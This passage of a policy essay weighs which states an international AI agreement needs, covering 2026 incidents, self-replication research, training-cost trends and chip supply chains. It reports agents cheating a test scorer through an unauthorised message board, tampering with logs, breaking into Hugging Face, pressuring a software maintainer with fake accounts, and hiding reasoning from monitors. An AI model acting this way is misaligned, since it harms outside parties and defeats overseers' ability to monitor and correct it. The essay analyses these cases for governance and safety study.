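The lead also gives governments warning only if laboratories tell them about alarming behaviour in new models, and companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let it publish its overall conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers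 move faster. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions leave other states with conclusions they cannot check. In the earlier exercise with four companies, METR had let any of them drop out silently.

Even an honest laboratory may not know when to raise the alarm. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could not be certain even after seeing extensive private data, so a foreign government relying on a published summary would find it much harder to tell.

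These points are consistent with the claim that the first dangerous agent will probably appear in a laboratory, but they make it less reassuring, because an early warning that stays inside one company is of little use to anyone else.

### The incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face fits the laboratory view well. METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control AI, investigated what OpenAI's agents did between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents were taking a hacking test in separate sandboxes, the sealed environments used to contain them. They set up an unauthorised message board and used it to help one another cheat. Around 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt, of Redwood, reports that most of the activity came from an unreleased model and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

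The investigators also read the agents' reasoning and found that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The agents tampered with some logs and looked for ways to disguise their cheating, but they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. There is no sign in this account that they sought lasting power.

According to Scientific American, OpenAI rebuilt the system, revoked credentials and deleted the message board, but the agents re-created the board by another method and carried on. Of the year's incidents, this came closest to meeting the second half of the strict definition, that people can't stop or correct a system. But deleting a message board is a much weaker measure than shutting the agents down.

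UK AISI set several models a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times. Its *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which attempted the challenge 43 times, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, and its staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

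The test conditions were unusually permissive. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, but it is better evidence of how the model would behave if its safeguards failed.

One charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by re-creating the situation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. Misunderstanding therefore explains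 only part of the behaviour, and the rest is not unique to one company's training.

Anthropic has also reported four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic searched its other transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Meta disclosed a similar error, after which one of its models exploited a vulnerability at another company. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had grouped together incidents with quite different causes, and that the incidents shared a lack of monitoring.

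A configuration error can give an agent the opportunity to attack a stranger, but it does not explain why the agent takes it, so better monitoring and correctly configured tests would not fully solve the problem. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed incidents of this kind to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It later retreated from that claim, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The results from Järviniemi and colleagues support the retreat.

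The incidents leave little doubt that agents will sometimes act against their operators' wishes, coordinate in large numbers and interfere with the records of what they have done. They provide much less evidence about whether agents could survive a determined attempt to stop them, because none of the agents faced one. The published accounts also don't report any agent copying its own weights to servers outside its developer's control.

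### Limited ability as the main protection

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's opinion of that argument. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and because of examples missing from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

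If this is correct, the protection is temporary, because the companies are trying to make models more capable. In the spring, METR predicted that agents would be able to start substantially more robust rogue deployments within months.

There are signs that this has begun. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills for the November article that unreleased models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They said some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written cover stories to satisfy the people monitoring them. In the spring, METR had thought that monitoring would probably work because models had to reason in readable text. If these accounts are accurate, one of the main safeguards has weakened in about half a year. The sources are anonymous and the companies have not published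 the tests, so it is impossible to tell how common the behaviour is, but the accounts are consistent with the direction METR predicted.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer can train a model, use it and lose control of it without ever publishing it or selling access. A ban on publishing weights would not apply to such a model, nor would a duty to test models before release. Neither rule would have covered Model 2, which Anthropic's staff were using heavily even though the company had no plans to release it externally. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory models that it trains and evaluates as part of ordinary research.

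The gap may soon widen. Mills reports that people at Anthropic, OpenAI and in the wider research community are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. The companies could still make money by selling products built on them. Withholding the models would be very effective against misuse that begins with a download, but it would do little about loss of control, because the agents would still work where they have the most computing power and access. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

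Strict rules on release could even make matters worse. If a company had to test a model for months before releasing it, but not before using it internally, it would have a reason to delay releasing its best models. Fewer outsiders would then examine them, and the gap between what the company knew and what governments knew would grow.

Companies have their own checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, for example, describes a review before internal deployment. But Calvin complains that a separate document, the company's frontier compliance framework, contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that Anthropic needs the flexibility. The company may well use that flexibility responsibly, but another state would still have no promise to rely on.

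Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, has suggested moving away from public release as the main safety checkpoint, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report* offers one alternative. It assessed each company's most capable internal models whether or not a release was coming, and METR designed the assessment to be repeated at regular intervals. An inspector working for an agreement could do the same, but would first have to know that the models existed, and would have to rely on the company or on some way of detecting large training runs from outside to find out.

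## Checking whether the two channels stay apart

Premise 2 links loss of control to the few laboratories that can train a frontier model. Whether people could download an agent capable of escaping depends on what open-weight agents can do now. How soon many more organisations could train one depends on how fast the computing power needed for a given ability is falling, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

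### Careless operators

Most research on keeping AI under control assumes an operator who wants to keep control. Frontier companies and governments usually do, since they can pay for monitoring and do not want to lose control of their own models. People who download open weights vary much more. Some will skip precautions because they are in a hurry or think the risk is silly, and a few because they want to see what happens. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, but someone will very likely repeat the experiment with a better model.

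People who worry about this argue that if nine developers withhold a dangerous model and a tenth publishes one just as capable, careless operators have the same capabilities as if all ten had published. Withheld weights can also leak. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but somebody leaked them to the public within about a week.

On this view, rules would also have to be global. An agent that escapes in a country without rules can do harm everywhere, and companies in strict countries could open subsidiaries in lax ones to keep using the models. Removing copies that people already have would take severe penalties and intrusive surveillance, and decades of laws have not ended film piracy. Governments would have to agree quickly, because open-weight models trail closed ones by only 4 to 7 months in cyberattack capability.

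The argument is convincing about operators but less convincing about who must agree, because few developers could publish such a model. Better training may eventually help too. Anthropic considers modular training, which it has researched with the firm AE Studio, a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

### Stronger defenders and scarce chips

The usual reply, from the laboratory view, is that developers will have stronger models to use against a rogue agent. Those models could also outcompete it for money, chips and progress in AI research. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, add that even if models eventually stopped improving at a task, the companies with the most chips could still run more copies in defence.

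This works only where defence is about as easy as attack. Pilz and colleagues single out biotechnology as a field that may greatly favour the attacker, so a rogue agent with a biological weapon could do enormous harm even if it were outclassed in every other respect.

Another reply is that publishing a model doesn't give anyone chips. A lack of chips hardly matters to someone who wants instructions for a weapon, but an agent that escapes from a hobbyist's server has only that server and whatever else it can earn or steal.

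Anthropic's research has since weakened this reply. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, suggest that small models may be only months from being able to spread across cheap internet-connected devices. Closing a data centre would not stop such an agent, because it would not be running in one. It might spread slowly, taking days to double. If it doubled every five days and nobody interfered, one copy would become 64 after a month and about 4,000 after two.

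Four thousand copies of a small model on cheap hardware are still much less capable than a frontier company's agents. Like ordinary computer worms, they would be hard to remove, but they would run slowly and make mistakes that a larger model would not. So the shortage of chips still limits what an escaped agent could achieve, even though it may soon do little to stop the agent from surviving.

### Evidence that models can copy themselves

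In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a separate threat. It was mostly hypothetical then. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five frontier models for UK AISI on the skills needed for self-replication. They concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although the models already had many of these skills and were improving rapidly.

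By May 2026, small open-weight models, which anyone can download, could copy themselves to other machines in tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, reports this result. The models were following instructions, so the study measured their ability and not their inclination. The researchers had also built easy targets, without the defences of a real company's systems. Air and colleagues expect finding suitable machines to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

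Leading companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. This may be reasonable, because a model that can copy itself but do little else is not much of a threat. But a government cannot count on the companies' own rules to stop the release of a model because it can replicate autonomously.

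There is much less evidence that models are inclined to self-replicate. Air and colleagues note that UK AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts, and that attempts in other experiments typically came in situations designed to provoke them. This is reassuring for closed models but matters less for open-weight ones, because a user can tell the model to self-replicate in one sentence.

Most of the agents that caused alarm in 2026 did not come from downloads. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) tabulates the year's incidents, which are largely from evaluations of frontier developers' own models, including a failed attempt to abort a test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. But such a record is bound to lean towards laboratories, because companies and testing institutes keep logs and sometimes publish what they find, whereas a hobbyist who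 loses track of an agent may never notice and has no duty to tell anyone.

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates agents that break into other people's systems, or out of their own containment, from agents that escape completely. Break-ins and breakouts have happened. Full escape is still hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks it may be near. The same seems true of open-weight agents. One could probably get away from a careless owner for a while, but nobody has shown one that could survive a serious effort to remove it.

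### Agents that people release on purpose

Air and colleagues treat the deliberate release of a self-spreading agent as a separate danger from an agent that escapes on its own. They see fewer barriers to deliberate release, because a person who releases a small open-weight agent already has the weights and a machine.

That person may not mean any harm. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents running on blockchains, shared records that thousands of computers maintain so that no single owner can alter them. People put agents there to earn money. The agent can keep its passwords inside protected hardware, where not even the person who deployed it can read them or take control of the agent. Responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the hardware maker, the network that sells the computing power and the holders of its tokens, none of whom can stop the agent alone.

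A live experiment has already come close to this. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites Spore.fun, in which agents held their own digital wallets and paid for their own computing power, and no human could intervene to stop them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls AI systems that can sustain and extend their own operation a near-term possibility. Such a system needs only a model good enough to earn more than it costs to run, not a frontier model.

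An agent that its owner cannot stop is a loss of control in the strict sense only once it starts doing things the owner objects to. If it trades harmlessly for years, the owner has no reason to want to stop it. If the owner released it to extort money from hospitals, it was misuse from the start, and the attacks would continue even if the owner changed their mind.

Whether an agent is "unstoppable" also depends on how much disruption people will accept to stop it. In 2016 the users of one blockchain halted a rogue program called The DAO, but only through a disputed change to the entire network. They were willing to do that once, in an emergency, but would be much less willing to do it for every agent that misbehaves. An agent that had copied itself to other networks would survive the change anyway.

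The mixed case complicates the argument for separation because it requires no more resources than misuse but ends in a loss of control. Limits on frontier training would affect it only through whatever models developers later published, while rules on release, and on companies that sell computing power without asking who is buying, would affect it directly. People drafting an agreement should therefore plan for it alongside misuse, even though the harm may be unintended.

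### Why training gets cheaper for everyone

The rest of the argument for separation depends on agents capable of escape remaining expensive to train. Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to show how this cost changes. If a developer invests *i* dollars, the price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and the quality of the training method determines how well a model trained with those operations performs, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Performance is therefore *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Chips get cheaper and training methods get better, so the same investment produces a better model every year.

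Any such improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also raises the performance that a given investment can buy, which they call the performance effect. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021, so the cost fell nearly fourfold a year. Over the same period, the companies that spent the most were building things no one could have built in 2017.

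The model predicts the order in which different actors will be able to build AI with a dangerous ability. A large developer trains the first agent that can escape. Some years later a mid-sized company can train one on its smaller budget, and eventually an individual can too. By then the large developer has something much more capable, because the improvements that helped the others also helped it.

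Leaders also increase their spending, which the simplest version of the model leaves out. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a leader tripled the size of its training runs every year while a smaller developer's stayed the same, a hundredfold gap between them would become a ten-thousandfold gap in 4.2 years. But a hundred times Anthropic's current rate of spending would be about $4 trillion a year, so this growth has to slow.

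The value of the leaders' advantage depends on how an escaped agent would do its damage. If it had to defeat defenders who use AI, the outcome would depend on the difference between its ability and theirs, and the performance effect keeps that difference large. If a fixed level of ability is enough, as it might be for designing a pathogen, the leaders' progress does not help much, and the access effect determines when the danger spreads. Pilz and colleagues therefore claim only that oversight of the biggest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

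### How long the training barrier might last

Any calculation has to start with a guess about how much compute it takes to train an escape-capable agent. Suppose it takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold each year. After *t* years the requirement is 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP, which reaches 10²⁴ FLOP when 3ᵗ = 100, so *t* = log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years.

At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100 chips for 29 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy 1,000 chips for the same time. Air and colleagues give rental prices equivalent to $2.50 to $4 an hour for each H100, so the larger run would cost about $170 million to $280 million and the smaller one $1.7 million to $2.8 million. Thousands of companies and almost every government could afford the smaller run. The final run is only part of the expense, because developers first need skilled staff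 and many experiments, but this preparation also becomes easier once somebody else has shown what works.

Threefold a year is one of the more cautious estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached it by studying open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists it alongside Epoch AI's earlier estimate that the training needed halves every eight months, and Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many different tests on a common scale and found faster improvement than earlier work, though its result was broadly consistent with that work.

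More recent estimates are higher and much less certain. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Two months earlier, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed an even faster rate. The result depends heavily on which rate is used.

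| Yearly fall in the training needed | Years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (bottom of Epoch AI's range) | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3-fold (*The Price of Progress*) | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 50-fold (top of Epoch AI's range) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A single server with eight H100 chips performs about 10²³ FLOP in a year. The last column therefore gives the time until the small actor who can now only run a model could also train one by using such a server for a year, assuming hardware does not improve.

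The range is so wide because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, and researchers have to infer ability from benchmarks that models quickly outgrow. Some developers also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. But the usual methods can also understate progress, because they miss much of the improvement in post-training, where a lot of recent progress has taken place.

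The estimates also measure slightly different things. MIRI looked at how quickly later developers match an ability that somebody else has already reached, which should be easier than reaching it first. That is the right comparison for an agreement meant to guard against imitators. One reader who commented on the online copy of MIRI's analysis thought sixtyfold was too high for this kind of catching up and threefold too low. A figure near Epoch AI's best guess, with a wide margin on either side, seems the most sensible one to plan with.

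The same rate might not continue under an agreement. Epoch AI's essay explains that some improvements help far more in large training runs. In one comparison of a modern design with an older one, the saving was 6.3-fold in a very small run and 26-fold in a run 30 times larger. If part of the measured progress comes from building larger models, a limit on the size of training runs might also slow the fall in the cost of a given ability. This is encouraging for people who want such a limit, but the supporting experiments used runs hundreds of thousands of times smaller than real ones.

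Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, do not rely on that effect. They expect models trained at the limit to become more capable, perhaps much more, as methods and data improve, so they also want to restrict research on better algorithms. Those restrictions would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

### The price of using a model

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This figure is easy to confuse with those above, but it measures what users pay to run a model, which falls for reasons unrelated to how much training the model needed, such as competition between providers. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given score fell between fivefold and tenfold a year, but only about threefold after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware.

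The 13-fold figure measures how quickly an existing agent becomes cheap to run in large numbers. As that happens, scarce chips provide less protection against a downloaded agent. The figure doesn't belong in the sum above, where it would give 1.8 years, an answer that could be right only by accident.

Cheaper hardware also shortens the training estimate. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the AI chip performance available for the same money doubles about every two years. Combined with a threefold yearly fall in the operations needed, this makes a given ability about 4.2 times cheaper to train each year, so the cost falls a hundredfold in 3.2 years instead of 4.2. Cheaper chips would not affect a treaty limit expressed in FLOP, but the number of organisations able to reach the limit would grow faster.

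### Distillation

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviews the patchy evidence and concludes that distillation probably cuts the computing power needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. The saving can be far greater for a narrow skill. Training the Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, an early open-weight reasoning model, reduced the computing power needed several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and more than a hundredfold on mathematics.

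Small copies perform much worse than the original, however. On the science test, R1 scored 71.5%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI also doubts that distillation can make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power, which is roughly what many Chinese and open-weight developers have. In 2025, Zhipu and MiniMax together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic did.

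This difference between narrow and broad abilities is some reason to think the two channels stay apart. Someone who wants help with one kind of attack may need only one skill, and distillation can transfer a single skill with little compute. An agent that has to escape, earn money, avoid detection and recover from setbacks needs many skills at once, and much of that ability probably comes from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks developers will still have to do much of that training themselves.

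A fivefold saving would shorten the 4.2-year estimate by about 1.5 years, or the two-year estimate by 0.7 years. The second subtraction is doubtful because the higher estimates of yearly progress already include some distilled models, so subtracting the saving again would count it twice.

Distillation also depends on access to the stronger model, so competitors can't distill models that a company keeps for internal use. Keeping the best models internal would delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities, but those models would not get the outside scrutiny that a release brings.

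### Abilities that appear after publication

Published weights can become more capable without any new release. Qwen2.5's weights, for example, were public before R1 existed, and developers later turned them into much better reasoners. By February 2025, 1,000 worked examples were enough to teach an existing model to reason at length. Anyone who had kept a copy of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, published in July 2024, could then have upgraded it for a tiny fraction of what Meta had spent on training.

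The delay between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent can therefore be shorter than an estimate based on release dates. Suppose a laboratory discovers how to make agents plan over several weeks, and the method leaks or someone else works it out. Developers elsewhere could apply it to the best weights already in circulation, perhaps within weeks, without training a new model from scratch.

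It also makes testing before release less conclusive, because testers can only measure abilities they know how to bring out. Some safety researchers would forbid publishing any model that can replicate and adapt on its own. Critics point out that a model might fall short of that threshold at release and cross it a year later, when nobody can withdraw it. They would rather judge models by the amount of training, which later discoveries cannot change.

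Their alternative also becomes outdated. A FLOP limit that excludes dangerous models this year will admit some of them in a few years, as the table of training estimates shows. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) warned that small, open-weight and later-augmented models would undermine any system that relied on measuring computing power. A common estimate at the time was that the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability fell a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. If newer estimates are right, the problem is arriving sooner than Kembery expected.

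### Which abilities stay scarce, and for how long

The separation has no single end date, because an agent could be dangerous in several ways and each faces a different obstacle.

| What the agent can do | What keeps the ability scarce | How long that may last |
|---|---|---|
| Copy itself across poorly defended machines | Very little | Months, counting from late 2026 |
| Help make a weapon that defenders cannot easily counter | No one has published a model that can do it | Usually less than a year after the first closed model |
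| Hold out against a frontier developer or a government | Many chips, and stronger models on the other side | As long as the stronger models stay under control |
| Make itself much more capable through AI research | Chips for experiments | As long as progress needs large experiments |

Simple self-copying is already close to happening outside the laboratory, and an agreement could do little to change that. An agreement could still affect which models are available to copy, which matters more because an agent's intelligence determines most of the harm it can do.

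The separation lasts longest where an escaped agent needs computing power. Epoch AI notes that laboratories use more of their computing power on experiments than on final training runs. An agent running on a few rented servers could not do such experiments, so it would be unlikely to improve itself faster than the laboratories hunting for it. A laboratory's own agents could do them, which is a good reason to expect the most serious form of loss of control to remain a problem of large data centres for some years.

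It is least durable for an ability that is dangerous at a fixed level and that developers are willing to publish. The cost of training hardly matters in that case, because one developer pays it and everyone else can use the published model. At the present lag, such an ability would be available for download about half a year after a closed model first had it. If states prevented publication, theft and large-scale distillation, an outsider would have to train the model independently. Epoch AI's best guess is that this would become a hundred times easier after two years, though it might take anywhere from one year to nearly seven.

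Rules on release can therefore provide a year or two of extra time, or several years if progress is slow. That period starts when a developer first trains the agent, which may be months before anyone outside the company hears about it.

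## Deciding which states must take part

Rules on release can gain time only if the right states adopt them. A drafter can identify those states by asking three questions about each risk: where could the harm start, which states could block it later, and how long would the agreement last if one of them stayed out?

The answer to the last question depends on the outside states' ability and on how much the parties can slow them down. Suppose outside state *i* needs *T*ᵢ months to build or publish what the agreement forbids, and the parties can delay it by another *D*ᵢ months, for example by refusing to sell it chips. The agreement then holds for the smallest value of *T*ᵢ + *D*ᵢ among the outside states. One state that needs 24 months but imports its chips might face 36 months of delay, for a total of 60. Another that needs 30 months but makes its own chips faces no delay. The agreement therefore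 holds for 30 months, and the drafter should recruit the second state first, although it is further behind.

Recruitment can stop once the states left out would need longer to catch up than the agreement's purpose requires. Software companies may need only six months to fix the flaws that a new model can find. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to postpone superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. Many more states could catch up in decades than in six months, so postponing superintelligence requires more parties.

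### Weakest links

The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied a similar problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagines a flat, round island whose owners each hold a wedge of land and build a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so if the owners build to heights *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, everyone's protection is min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). This is a weakest-link problem. In a best-shot problem, protection is the maximum instead, as when several anti-missile batteries defend a city against one incoming missile and a single hit is enough to save it.

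Scott Barrett applies the idea to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Smallpox could return from any country that still had it, so eradication depended on the countries least able to vaccinate. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Rich states had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones.

Misuse and loss of control both look like weakest-link problems. One published model can undo the restraint of every other developer, and an escaped agent can do harm far from the country that trained it. On this view, the two risks differ mainly in how many states could cause a failure. If each state had an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year, an agreement that relied on two states would have a 96% chance of lasting the year. With ten states the chance would be 82%, and with 190 it would be 2%. Real failures would not be independent, since one defection encourages others,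 but an agreement that had to stop every dangerous user in every country would still be hopeless.

The comparison with dikes is imperfect, however. An owner who builds too low saves only some labour and floods their own land. But a state that lets its companies train or publish dangerous models gains customers and perhaps military power, while much of the harm may fall on other countries. Barrett puts problems like this in a separate category, mutual restraint, in which states must agree on what they will not do. Rich countries could pay for vaccination in Somalia, but nobody can pay a great power enough to give up an advantage it thinks decisive.

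Defence against AI is also partly a best-shot problem, because one company's fix for a software flaw, or one laboratory's stronger model, can protect everybody. A state outside the agreement is therefore less dangerous where defenders can respond quickly. The danger is greatest in biology, where they can't.

### Where misuse could start

An agreement on releasing downloadable models first needs the few states whose developers can publish one near the frontier, even though people who might misuse it live in every country. At present those states are the United States and China.

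If only the United States limited the publication of open-weight models, attackers would lose little, because the most capable ones are Chinese. If only China did, attackers could use American open models, which are currently weaker. If both countries did, attackers could still use models from developers such as France's Mistral, and from any others that caught up.

More suppliers can appear quickly. In June 2026 the United States put export controls on an AI model for the first time, restricting one of Anthropic's. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, according to an article in Lawfare, and a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model. A Japanese laboratory advertised its new model as free of the risk of export controls. Rio has no frontier laboratory and based its model on Alibaba's Qwen. So a government without a frontier laboratory can publish a model, but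 only by starting from weights that somebody else has released. If the United States and China stopped publishing their most capable models, imitators would have to work from older ones.

A state whose hackers could steal model weights is also a possible source of risk, even if it has no AI industry, but its signature on an agreement would be worth little.

States further down the supply chain host download sites, rent out servers and provide laboratory equipment. They can make an attack harder, but they cannot recall a model once it is released. China bans Hugging Face, yet 41% of the models people download from the site come from Chinese companies, according to The Wire China. If one of these states stays out of the agreement, attackers can go there to avoid checks on customers. This would weaken the agreement, but much less than if a state whose developer supplies the whole world stayed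 out.

### Where loss of control could start

The list of states that must take part begins with those whose companies train and run frontier models. The location of data centres alone doesn't identify these states, because a company can rent chips abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in November 2026, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A drafter should therefore list both the states that host large clusters and the home states of the companies that use them.

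A few other places could slow down almost any AI developer because they control parts of the supply chain for AI chips. In a reply to critics of its proposed halt, MIRI describes how narrow that chain is. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. One American and two South Korean companies dominate the market for the memory these chips need. China is trying to reproduce every step, but progress is slow. MIRI thinks that if China, the United States and America's close allies all joined, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

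Taiwan is a diplomatic problem because most governments, including the American and Chinese ones, do not recognise it as a state, and China would object if it signed a treaty as one. It would probably have to take part through its own export rules, or the parties would have to bind TSMC through its suppliers and customers.

Most other countries would need only to promise the parties that they would help shut down an escaped agent. The agent might rent servers there but would lack its developer's large clusters.

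### How broad the published proposals are

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must extend to all countries. These estimates cover only the time a rival would need to reach the present frontier. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence, so the danger might come some time after a rival catches up.

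The size of the American lead is also uncertain. Finke puts it at around seven months, but Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite leading Chinese AI founders who think a shortage of computing power leaves their country roughly two years behind. Both could be right if Chinese developers get unusually good results from limited hardware. The seven-month figure would then be the better guide to what people can download, and the two-year figure to which country could run and improve the most agents.

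Critics of MIRI's plan object that a country outside it could build superintelligence itself. MIRI agrees that one reckless project could negate everyone else's caution, so the halt has to reach every country. But it argues that by controlling chips, a coalition could still achieve this without every government's consent.

States outside the agreement would cause problems even if they never came close to superintelligence. The parties would have to pay to monitor them, which would be hardest for small members with little intelligence capacity. A party might secretly move forbidden research abroad, and a few emigrating experts could greatly strengthen a small programme. Companies would lobby their governments not to join while competitors elsewhere avoided the costs. MIRI proposes that the ban on assisting such research apply to people and companies wherever they go, and that responses to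 violators escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and, in extreme cases, the destruction of hardware.

North Korea and Iran, which MIRI cites as good examples of how the world can treat countries that pursue forbidden technology, are at best mixed evidence. North Korea built nuclear weapons and has kept them despite crippling sanctions, and in a weakest-link problem one such failure may be enough. Iran's opponents have repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear programme, but they would think much harder before attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed state such as Russia.

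Finke regards his agreement between the NATO members and China as a pessimistic case, because he expects these countries to press others until every state that could house frontier development has joined. The membership is a little odd as a list of necessary parties, because it includes the Netherlands, where ASML is based, but leaves out Taiwan and South Korea, which supply most of the chips and much of the memory. It also includes many countries with no frontier AI industry.

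Finke also explains how an outsider's progress could give parties legal grounds to leave the agreement. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, under strict conditions. He thinks a non-party with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties would probably count as such a change. That prospect might be enough to make a party leave before the outsider had finished its model.

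In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei calls for global testing rather than a halt, and accepts that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thinks this may be possible because preventing AI-assisted biological weapons is in China's interest too. He also asks the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. The two policies are compatible in principle, but China may well expect some relief from the export restrictions in return for agreeing to testing.

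None of these proposals follows the simple split in which misuse needs many states and loss of control needs few. MIRI wants universal coverage mainly because of loss of control. Finke uses one set of signatories for an agreement whose concerns range from engineered pandemics to autonomous AI. Amodei wants one testing requirement to cover both risks. His "global" requirement would also bind fewer states than it seems to, since a duty to test binds only states with developers capable of building such a model.

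Applying the three questions to both risks gives a list with a good deal of overlap.

| States | Misuse of downloaded models | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | If either keeps publishing near-frontier models, users everywhere have them | If either stays out, it can catch up in six months to two years |
| Others with capable developers or many chips | Could publish a comparable model perhaps a couple of years later | Could train a comparable agent perhaps a couple of years later |
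| Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea | Cannot affect a model that is already public | Could delay most outsiders by withholding chips, machines and memory |
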